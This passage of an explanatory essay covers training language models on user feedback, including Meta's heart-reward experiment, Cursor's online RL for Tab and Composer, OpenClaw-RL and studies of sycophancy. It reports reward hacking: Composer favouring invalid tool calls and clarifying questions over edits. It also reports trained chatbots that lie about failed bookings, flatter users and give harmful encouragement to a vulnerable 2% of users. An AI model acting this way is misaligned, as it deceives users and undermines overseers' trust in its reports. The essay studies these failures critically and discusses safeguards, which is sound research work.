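The usual update in reinforcement learning follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change to the parameters that makes response $y$ more likely. The update combines these changes in proportion to the rewards. This works only if the responses come from the policy being updated, as Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain point out in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an account of how Cursor trains its autocomplete model.

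A developer can still use older responses by giving each one an importance weight. This is the probability of the response under the current policy divided by its probability under the logging policy $\mu$, the version that wrote it. For a response of $T$ tokens, the weight is a product of $T$ ratios:

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

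If the new version gives each token of a 100-token response a probability 5% higher than the old version did, the response's weight is $1.05^{100} \approx 131$. If each probability is 5% lower for another 100-token response, its weight is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. The first response then counts about 22,000 times as much as the second, although the model has changed only slightly at each token. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions sessions of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Over 100,000 tokens, even a probability ratio of 1.001 per token gives a weight above $10^{43}$.

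Large weights make the result depend on very few users. Suppose the old version wrote response A 99% of the time and response B 1% of the time, and the new version writes each half the time. Users are satisfied with 60% of A responses and 80% of B responses, so the new version should satisfy 70% of them. Out of 1,000 stored responses, 990 are A, with a weight of about 0.5 each, and ten are B, with a weight of 50 each. The ten users who saw B count for as much as the other 990 combined. If one of the ten had reacted differently, the estimate for the new version would change by five percentage points.

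The usual remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 25, the B responses make up a third of the total weight instead of half. One user's reaction then moves the estimate by only 3.3 points, and the typical random error falls from 6.4 points to 4.3. But the estimate averages about 67% instead of 70%, because the cap shifts it towards the old version's mix of responses. Accepting this bias to reduce the variance is worthwhile here, but it wouldn't be with a million responses, when the random error would be small even without the cap and the bias would remain.

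Systems for language models often limit the ratio for each token instead, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. A ratio of 1.05 is well within those limits, so training would not account for the factor of 131 that builds up over the whole response. Limiting the ratio for each token also introduces bias, which stays small only if the two versions are similar.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that the logging policy's probabilities are mathematically equivalent to the chances of receiving each treatment in a study of treatment effects. No weighting of the data can show the effect of a treatment that nobody received, or of a response that the old version of the model never wrote.

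Fresh data avoid these problems, because every importance weight is exactly one when the current version of the model wrote the responses. Cursor tries to keep its data nearly as fresh in simulated training. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's servers can switch to newer parameters mid-session, so a more recent version of the model generates the later tokens.

### Meta's training on hearts

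Meta's project, which Han and colleagues call reinforcement learning from user feedback (RLUF), completed the loop once. The reward model started from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It estimated the chance that a user would add a heart to a response, given the response, the user's latest message and up to ten earlier turns. Its training set had one million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. Hearts were therefore about a hundred times as common as in real use, which inflated the scores, though inflated scores can still be used to rank responses. On average, the reward model gave the original chatbot's responses a 2.2% chance of a heart, when the real rate was about 0.1%.

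The reward model scored a response that had received a heart above one that had not about 85% of the time. But the two responses came from different conversations, and some kinds of conversation attract far more hearts than others, so the model could do well partly by detecting the kind of conversation. The 85% figure therefore overstates how useful the model is for training, which requires it to distinguish between responses to the same message.

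Han and colleagues used public comparisons by annotators to test whether a reward model could learn from single responses. They kept one response at random from each pair and trained the model on those. It was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two responses than a model trained on complete pairs. But this test was easier than learning from hearts, where the conversation is a strong clue to whether the response was good. Because the responses in the test were chosen at random, the request gave no such clue.

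Their other check was more convincing. They used the reward model to score responses to 10,000 fixed prompts from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when Meta had tested it on users. The correlation was 0.95. However, none of the ten versions had been trained on the scores, so none could have learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

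Meta then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The model generated four responses to each prompt, and training made the one that a reward model scored highest more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Helpfulness, safety and hearts each had their own reward model and prompts. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in one version, 0.1 in the moderate version (9% of the total weight) and 0.3 in the aggressive version (23%).

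Finally, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

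Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are misleading because only differences between reward scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing about the model but would shrink the 16% to about 2%. Under the usual formula for reward models, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 from the baseline means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version. Annotators would probably have noticed that the aggressive version was less helpful, but the 16% figure overstates the loss.

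The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The trained versions were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and ended responses with about half as many follow-up questions. Response length hardly changed, which rules out one common form of reward hacking, making responses longer.

Users often give hearts to friendly goodbyes, so the aggressive version also learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. One user typed gibberish several times and received a farewell each time, including wishes for a fantastic rest of the day.

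But goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. If responses containing "bye" were still twice as likely as average to receive a heart, the extra goodbyes in the aggressive version would have raised the rate of hearts by only about 2%, whereas Meta measured a 28% increase. Most of the increase must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone, so removing every unnecessary goodbye would still leave a model that had mainly learned to charm users.

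Each reward had its own prompts, so training may not have discouraged useless goodbyes enough on the prompts used for the hearts reward. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the response also scores high for helpfulness, so that charm can't make up for being unhelpful. They did not try this, but limited the problem by giving the hearts reward a lower weight.

### Checking the A/B test

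The calculation in the paper uses one million prompts per version. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, that means about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. If the moderate version had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 3.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for its improvement runs from 0.7% to 19%, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the reported figure.

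The test was also small for an effect of this size. The number of prompts $n$ that each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.1% and $p_2$ is 0.1097%. This gives about 1.7 million prompts. With one million, the chance of detecting a true 9.7% increase was only about 57%. When a test has so little power, the results that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect, because smaller estimates wouldn't have reached it.

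A further problem is that Meta assigned users at random but treated every prompt as independent. Someone who gives hearts freely may do so ten times in one evening, and those ten hearts tell Meta less than one heart each from ten people. If each user sends $m$ prompts, and $\rho$ measures how similar one user's reactions are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the variance grows by a factor of

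$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The moderate version's result stops being significant once the variance is about 18% larger than Meta assumed. At ten prompts per user, a $\rho$ of just 0.02 is enough to increase the variance that much. The aggressive version's result would stay significant even if the variance were almost nine times as large as assumed. The evidence that training on hearts can produce more hearts is therefore strong, but the evidence for the moderate version, which Han and colleagues consider the better balance, is weak.

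They did not report whether users of the new versions returned more often, even though one reason for choosing hearts was their link to return visits.

### Cursor Tab: accept or reject

Cursor's Tab model runs every time a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. It can suggest a change to the code, which the user can accept by pressing tab. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

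One way to avoid showing bad suggestions is to use a second model that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion and hides the unpromising ones. GitHub Copilot used such a filter in 2022, based on 11 features such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained its Tab model not to make bad suggestions.

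The reward in Jackson and colleagues' simplified example is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero if the model shows nothing. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. A developer can set a different threshold by changing the two numbers. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

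Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Suppose the previous model had shown 100 suggestions, of which users accepted 25 and rejected 75. The new one would show 79, of which users would accept 25 and reject 54. The benefit was fewer interruptions, as Cursor wanted, though the post doesn't report whether programmers worked faster.

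RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce this loop with open software. Its code editor records a rejection if the user doesn't press tab within ten seconds, even if they are still reading the suggestion. The developers had too few users for a real test, so they used a language model to score the suggestions from 0 to 10. Training raised the average score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 4.5 to 6.9, while a model from the same family with 32 billion parameters scored 6.5 without this training. The software works, but the smaller model may only have learned to write suggestions that the scoring model rates highly, and the experiment didn't measure whether users found them better.

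The project also ran into a problem that affects all live training, which is that a user normally sees only one response to a request. In simulated training, the model usually attempts the same task many times, and a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each attempt with the group's average. If only one of 16 attempts succeeds, it gets a large reward, but if 15 succeed, the task was easy and each success gets a small one. A single response has no group to be compared with. RLinf used a method that doesn't need groups, but its updates are noisier because a good reaction may be due to an easy request.

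### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is much larger than Tab and edits whole projects. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions for each update, because the rewards are so noisy that small batches show no progress. The full cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data entirely or almost entirely on-policy.

Cursor tested the method on users of Composer 1.5 who let Cursor choose the model for them:

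| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time to respond | −10.3% |

If the second figure is a relative change, a company whose users complain 18,000 times a day would get about 560 fewer complaints a day, a modest but useful improvement. However, Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, numbers of users or margins of error, so outsiders can't check these results the way they can check Meta's. The first two measures are also close to the signals the model trains on, and the new version was faster, which may by itself have made users more patient. The direction of the results is plausible, since edits and complaints improved together, but their size is uncertain.

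The same post gives unusually detailed examples of reward hacking. Composer reads files and runs commands by calling tools. To clean the data, Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid tool call, which had the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. Suppose a proper attempt at a hard task fails four times out of five, and the rewards are 1 for success and −1 for failure. A proper attempt then gets an average reward of −0.6, which is worse than the zero for an invalid call. Training therefore made proper attempts less likely on such tasks and invalid calls more likely. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

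The other problem was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are welcome when a request is ambiguous, but asking never earned a lower reward than editing, so the share of responses with edits fell. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilized. The post doesn't describe the change.

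Tab earns zero reward when it suggests nothing, which correctly trains it to make no suggestion when its confidence is low. Composer's two faults had the same structure. Each let it earn zero in a way nobody had intended, and each left the user without working code.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. A simulated test records a hack as a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done complain, so each hack becomes a bug report. This is true only if the complaints affect the reward. Users surely disliked the broken tool calls, but Cursor's pipeline discarded those examples. In Meta's case, users rewarded the behaviour that the model then overdid. Live users can expose faults that a simulation would miss, but the company still has to look for them, as Cursor did when it tracked how often Composer edited code.

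### What Cursor has reported since

Live training is a small part of how Cursor builds its models. Cursor trained Composer 2, released in March 2026, mainly in simulated sessions that copy the real product. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explained why in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital interview from a few weeks later. He said that live training was still inefficient, because its steps have to be very large and the processors sit idle while users react. It also can't create a good model from scratch, since nobody uses a bad model long enough to give feedback on it. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first.

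Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides the computing infrastructure, said that a strange response wastes some computing time in a simulation, but in live training a user has to put up with it. He called live training the "cherry on top". Cassano expects the cycle to become longer again as agents take on longer tasks, since a five-hour cycle is impossible if a task takes a day.

Cursor's later announcements emphasize tasks that Cursor constructs itself. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. It also learned from short written hints. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a list of available tools at that point and trains the model to respond as it would have with the list. This resembles self-distillation from users' follow-up messages, except that Cursor writes the hints. Cursor's *Introducing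 Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, mentions trillions of tokens of data from Cursor, including interactions between developers and agents, but it describes the reinforcement learning as taking place in constructed environments, many of them built by other agents. For the newer Grok 4.7, Cursor favoured problems that take many hours to complete.

Neither the Composer 2.5 nor the Grok 4.5 announcement includes new A/B results, so the three figures for Composer 1.5 remain the main public evidence for this kind of training at Cursor. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on November 30 that the product is now called Grok Build.

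### OpenClaw-RL: replies and tool results

Few research groups have millions of users, but training a personal agent might require only one. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents open software for training an agent while its user continues to work with it. The agent, OpenClaw, works on the user's computer.

A judge model reads each action and what comes next, which may be a reply from the user or a tool result, such as an error message or a passed test. It votes several times on whether the action was good, bad or neutral, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the next message also shows how to do better, the judge writes a short hint, such as "check the file first". The system then trains the model by self-distillation, using the hint in place of the user's full message.

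Rewards are available for almost every action but provide little information about what to change. Hints are rarer and more precise, but a poor one can destabilize training. The researchers therefore generate several hints and choose the one that changes the model's most probable tokens least. They also cap the size of each difference in log probability at 1. In the invented example where the user wanted only "YES" and the model added a comma, the comma's advantage was −2.3, which the cap would change to −1. The cap again adds some bias but makes training more stable.

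To test the system, the team used Qwen3-32B to simulate three people. A student wanted homework solutions that didn't look as if AI had written them, which meant no bold text or numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!". The tasks came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The first message in each session never mentioned these preferences. The team counted how many sessions it took until the model satisfied the user with its first response three times in a row. The table gives averages over the three users and five trials:

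| Method | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored notes, no training) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored notes, no training) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining rewards and hints clearly worked better than either alone. But when each user had their own model, which is the natural arrangement for a personal agent, training was no faster than saving notes about what the user liked and adding them to the prompt. Wang and colleagues consider training more sustainable because notes make every later prompt longer. However, notes are easier to read, correct and delete.

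Training was faster when the three users shared a model, and the researchers suggest this is because the users' preferences are related. It probably also helped that one user wanted solutions, one wanted grading and one wanted comments, so the model could infer from the task which style to use. If two teachers asked for the same kind of comment, but one liked praise and the other found it insincere, their reactions would train the shared model toward conflicting styles. Separate notes for each teacher would let it satisfy both.

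Each simulated user also had one fixed preference and asked for a revision whenever a response didn't meet it, so ten sessions is an optimistic estimate for real people.

The team tested tool results separately, without simulated users. An agent rewarded for each step as well as for the final result scored 0.25 on mathematics problems solved with tools, compared with 0.19 for one rewarded only for the final result. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, the scores were 0.33 and 0.31, but the test tasks came from the training set. When each step is judged, an agent can learn from an error message halfway through a long task, even if the user never looks at that step.

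## When users approve of answers that do not help them

A user who gives the faulty photo program a thumbs-up may not notice the wrong dates until they look for pictures of a wedding six months later, after the company has already trained the model on their approval.

### Why approval and benefit differ

This user approved before the harm was apparent. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), discusses other reasons for misplaced approval. Users often lack the knowledge to check an answer, such as a plausible but wrong drug dose. They may also never see a failure. If an assistant gets an error while booking a flight but reports that the booking went through, the user will probably thank it.

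People also like to hear that they are right. A model is sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. This problem may be harder to correct than the others. The owner of the photos eventually found the fault, but someone who hears that their sister was entirely to blame for a quarrel may never learn otherwise.

A small difference in approval can change a model a great deal. Suppose users often ask a chatbot about their quarrels, and it takes their side in 20% of its answers. They approve of 80% of those answers, but of only 70% of the answers that point out a fault of their own. If the reward is the chance of approval, the best policy under the usual objective multiplies the odds of taking the user's side by

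$$e^{(0.8-0.7)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds that the model takes the user's side rise by a factor of 7.4, and it does so 65% of the time. With $\beta = 0.02$, it does so 97% of the time, although users were nearly as happy with the franker answers.

Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that stronger training makes a model more sycophantic if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. For example, they might make up 20% of all its answers but 35% of the highest-scoring ones. This can happen even if the starting model isn't very sycophantic.

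### What Claude's users rated highly

In the largest study of real conversations on this question, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million chats with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user let the model make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each risk from none to severe.

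Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. False beliefs often began when users asked the model to confirm a suspicion, such as that they were under surveillance, and it did so emphatically. They seldom began with something the model had made up.

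In a separate set of more than 500,000 chats that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. This was true of all three risks and consistent across subjects.

Ratings were much lower when there were signs that the harm had happened and the user regretted it. For example, some users sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". When users appeared to have adopted a false belief, however, their ratings were above average. People probably give lower ratings for harm they have noticed, and someone who holds a false belief doesn't know that it is false.

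Users chose whether to give these ratings, so selection bias could produce the same pattern, for instance if satisfied users were especially likely to rate risky conversations. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker answer. The study therefore shows that training on these ratings would have rewarded risky conversations, but not that users liked the risky parts.

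Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change how often the selected answers were risky. The reward model therefore did not favour risky answers as users' ratings had, but it did little to discourage them.

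### How people rate sycophantic advice

An experiment can avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning people to different answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of their three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict described on a Reddit forum where readers decide who is in the wrong. The readers had blamed the person who posted. Participants saw a reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the readers. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

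The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Experiment | Quality of the answer | Would use it again | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +0.64 | +0.83 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, adviser described as human or AI | +0.90 | +0.96 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
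| Own conflict, live chat | +0.46 | +0.61 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the sycophantic answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In messages they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologized or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. A warmer tone did not significantly change whether they thought they were right.

Participants described the sycophantic and critical versions as objective at about the same rate. In its article on the research, Stanford University (2026) suggests one reason is that the models seldom said outright that users were right. When a user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model answered that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

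The experiments compared approving answers with disapproving ones but included no balanced answer, so they can't show that people prefer flattery to balance. This matters most in the live chats, where nobody had established who was at fault. The critical version was told to disapprove whatever the person had done, so some of its low ratings may have been deserved. The imagined conflicts are better evidence because the critical answer there agreed with most readers. Together, the experiments show that ratings can favour the answer that leaves people less willing to make amends. Measuring return visits may not solve this problem, since people were also more inclined to return to the sycophantic adviser.

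### From Chai to the GPT-4o update

Companies were optimizing chatbots for users' reactions before these experiments. In 2023, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, by Irvine and colleagues, described the method used by Chai, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Chai trained a reward model to predict signs of engagement, such as whether the user would continue the conversation. The chatbot then wrote several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In A/B tests, the average conversation became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. Longer conversations may well be better on an entertainment app, but the same reward could do harm in a chatbot that people ask for medical advice.

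OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of training on user approval making a general-purpose chatbot more sycophantic. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of users, and included more recent data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own, but it believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had limited sycophancy.

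The new version did well on most of OpenAI's tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, mostly in tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, which could have measured what they had noticed. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts and released the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

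OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The model flattered people, and it also fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test could hardly have caught this, because its measures included thumbs ratings and users' choices between two answers. The testers were asking whether the answers were good, but those ratings and choices measured user approval, which the model had just been trained to win.

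OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on May 2, it blamed the combination of changes and added that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It still described the thumbs signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is fair, though a thumbs-down can also mean the model told someone an unwelcome truth. The account doesn't give the weight of the new reward or compare the update with a version trained without it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

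### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues had tested the danger six months earlier, in a more extreme form. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024 with safety training, on the approval of simulated users. In each round, the chatbot talked with a language model that played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the chatbot with KTO, using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, and started the next round with the updated chatbot.

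They tried four settings:

| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs again | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket when the booking system fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
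| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model seldom showed the harmful behaviour in most settings, but the behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters.

The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement and the rest approved of sound advice. The model learned to recognize the 2% from background on the user that came with each conversation. It encouraged them to do harmful things and gave everyone else sound advice, since this earned approval from both groups. Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 5% of a chatbot's conversations resembled therapy and 2% of those were with such users, only one conversation in a thousand would be affected.

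The researchers then tried to prevent the damage. Mixing in examples from safety training did little, even when they made up to 75% of the data. Filtering out conversations that GPT-4o-mini flagged as harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the model from lying about the result, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter targeted obvious harm, so training favoured a subtler way to avoid admitting the error.

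Models that had learned to encourage drug use often scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Extra safety training improved some of these scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so the scores could give a company false confidence in its model.

The main objection is that no real person gave any of this feedback. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and they concede that the setting with harmful advice is unrealistic. They reply that the 2% result requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and programming questions. That makes the mechanism believable. Sharma and colleagues' ratings suggest that some real users do give such feedback, but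 how many would is unknown.

### Later experiments

Later studies have found similar effects in newer models. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) built a setting inspired by the 2% experiment, in which users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI and giving sound answers to sceptical ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B learned to agree with the trusting users. Carroll also led the earlier study, and the reward directly favoured this behaviour. The result therefore confirms that a newer model can learn such targeting, but it is weak evidence about the effects of real feedback.

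In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model isn't told which users want approval. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be empathetic, using simulated users' emotional reactions as the reward. The share of these users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from zero to half. The researchers then gave the model 1,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, half of them written by people whom readers had blamed.

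Before training, the model told 34% of the blamed posters that they were not in the wrong. This share rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of approval-seeking users in training, and did not change when there were no such users. It rose almost as much for people who explicitly asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as for people who made no request (13 points).

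The model had not lost its ability to tell who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues showed this with two measures from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the share of blameless posters the model supports, $F$ is the share of blamed posters it supports, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A larger $d'$ means the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means it supports people more readily. The untrained model supported 61% of blameless posters and 34% of blamed ones, which gives a $d'$ of 0.69 and a $c$ of 0.07. Raising the share of approval-seeking users from zero to half lowered $c$ by 0.46, while $d'$ did not fall. Starting from the untrained model's values, the same drop in $c$ with $d'$ unchanged would raise support to 77% of blameless posters and 52% of blamed ones.

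When the model could see each user's goal during training, it mostly learned to target particular users, as in the 2% experiment. It supported at least 96% of the people who wanted approval, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of other users. Real chatbots fall somewhere between these cases. People rarely say they want to be flattered, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations may be able to guess. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

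All of these users were simulated too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that simulated audiences preferred, then showed the results to real people. Deception and other harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, usually from a low level. False claims rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in one model's social media posts but fell in the other's.

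In 925 comparisons, real people chose the sales pitch of a model trained to win simulated customers' approval over the original model's pitch 56.2% of the time. Learning to win approval from simulated customers can therefore help a model win it from real ones. But the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so false claims can explain very little of the improvement. Most of it must have come from more persuasive writing, which is not harmful in itself.

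### Limiting the weight of approval

The simplest safeguard is to give approval a small weight. If $m$ is the main reward, $a$ is the predicted approval and $w$ is its weight, the total is $m + wa$. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer wins only if

$$w > \frac{0.8 - 0.6}{0.9 - 0.4} = 0.4$$

A weight of 0.1 would be safe here, but only if the main reward is higher for the honest answer. If the main reward is 0.8 for both answers, any positive weight favours flattery. Anthropic's reward model was close to neutral between risky and safer answers, so this can easily happen. Meta's chatbot learned its needless goodbyes even when hearts made up only 9% of the total weight.

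### Requiring a correct or safe answer

A company can also count approval only if the answer passes a separate test, as Han and colleagues suggested for hearts. This works well when the system has a record of what happened. For example, a user can't see that a booking failed, but the company's log shows the error, so a fixed rule can penalize any answer that says the booking succeeded. Withholding the reward may not be enough, as Cursor found with invalid tool calls.

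For personal advice, a company usually has to rely on an LLM judge, which may also approve of answers that do not help the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that training can make a model more sycophantic when the judge's scoring rules count validating people or correcting them less as being supportive. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotional reward with a general rating of the whole conversation, from a judge that did not know what the user wanted. Having half the users seek approval still raised the model's support for blamed posters who had asked for honesty, by 13 points compared with 17 under the emotional reward. The judge could read the users' pleased replies, which probably influenced its rating. A judge that sees only the request and the answer would be more independent, but it would also miss honest complaints.

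Penalizing agreement does not reliably reduce sycophancy either. Zhang and colleagues tried several penalties, and models became less sycophantic in some training runs and more sycophantic in others. A penalty can also make a model contradict people who are right.

### Sycophancy tests that can block a release

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This rule is sensible because it gives testers with doubts some power to stop a model that users like, but its value depends on how well the tests detect sycophancy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen models' scores on a common sycophancy test changed by no more than about four points, while their support for posters who had been blamed rose by six to 25 points.

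A better test would resemble the conversations used in training. It should include both people who are in the wrong and people who are in the right, since a model that criticizes everyone would otherwise pass. Some of these people should ask for an honest opinion. To detect whether a model targets certain users, the tester could send the same request with different user histories and compare the answers. A model that warns a sceptical user about a drug but encourages a lonely one to take it would fail, even if its average score was good.

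### Asking again later

OpenAI also announced in its first statement that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it reported no results. Delayed ratings could catch some failures. The owner of the wrongly dated photos would give a different rating after six months, as would someone whose AI-written message had ended a friendship. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who regretted what they had done gave low ratings, which suggests that people change their verdict when they see the consequences.

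But waiting to ask for a rating helps only if the user has found out by then that the answer didn't help. The users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, and a person who was told they needn't apologize to their sister, and never did, may remain grateful for the advice. Delayed ratings also have the drawbacks of other slow signals, so they are better suited to checking a sample of conversations than to providing the main reward.

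### Leaving some approval out

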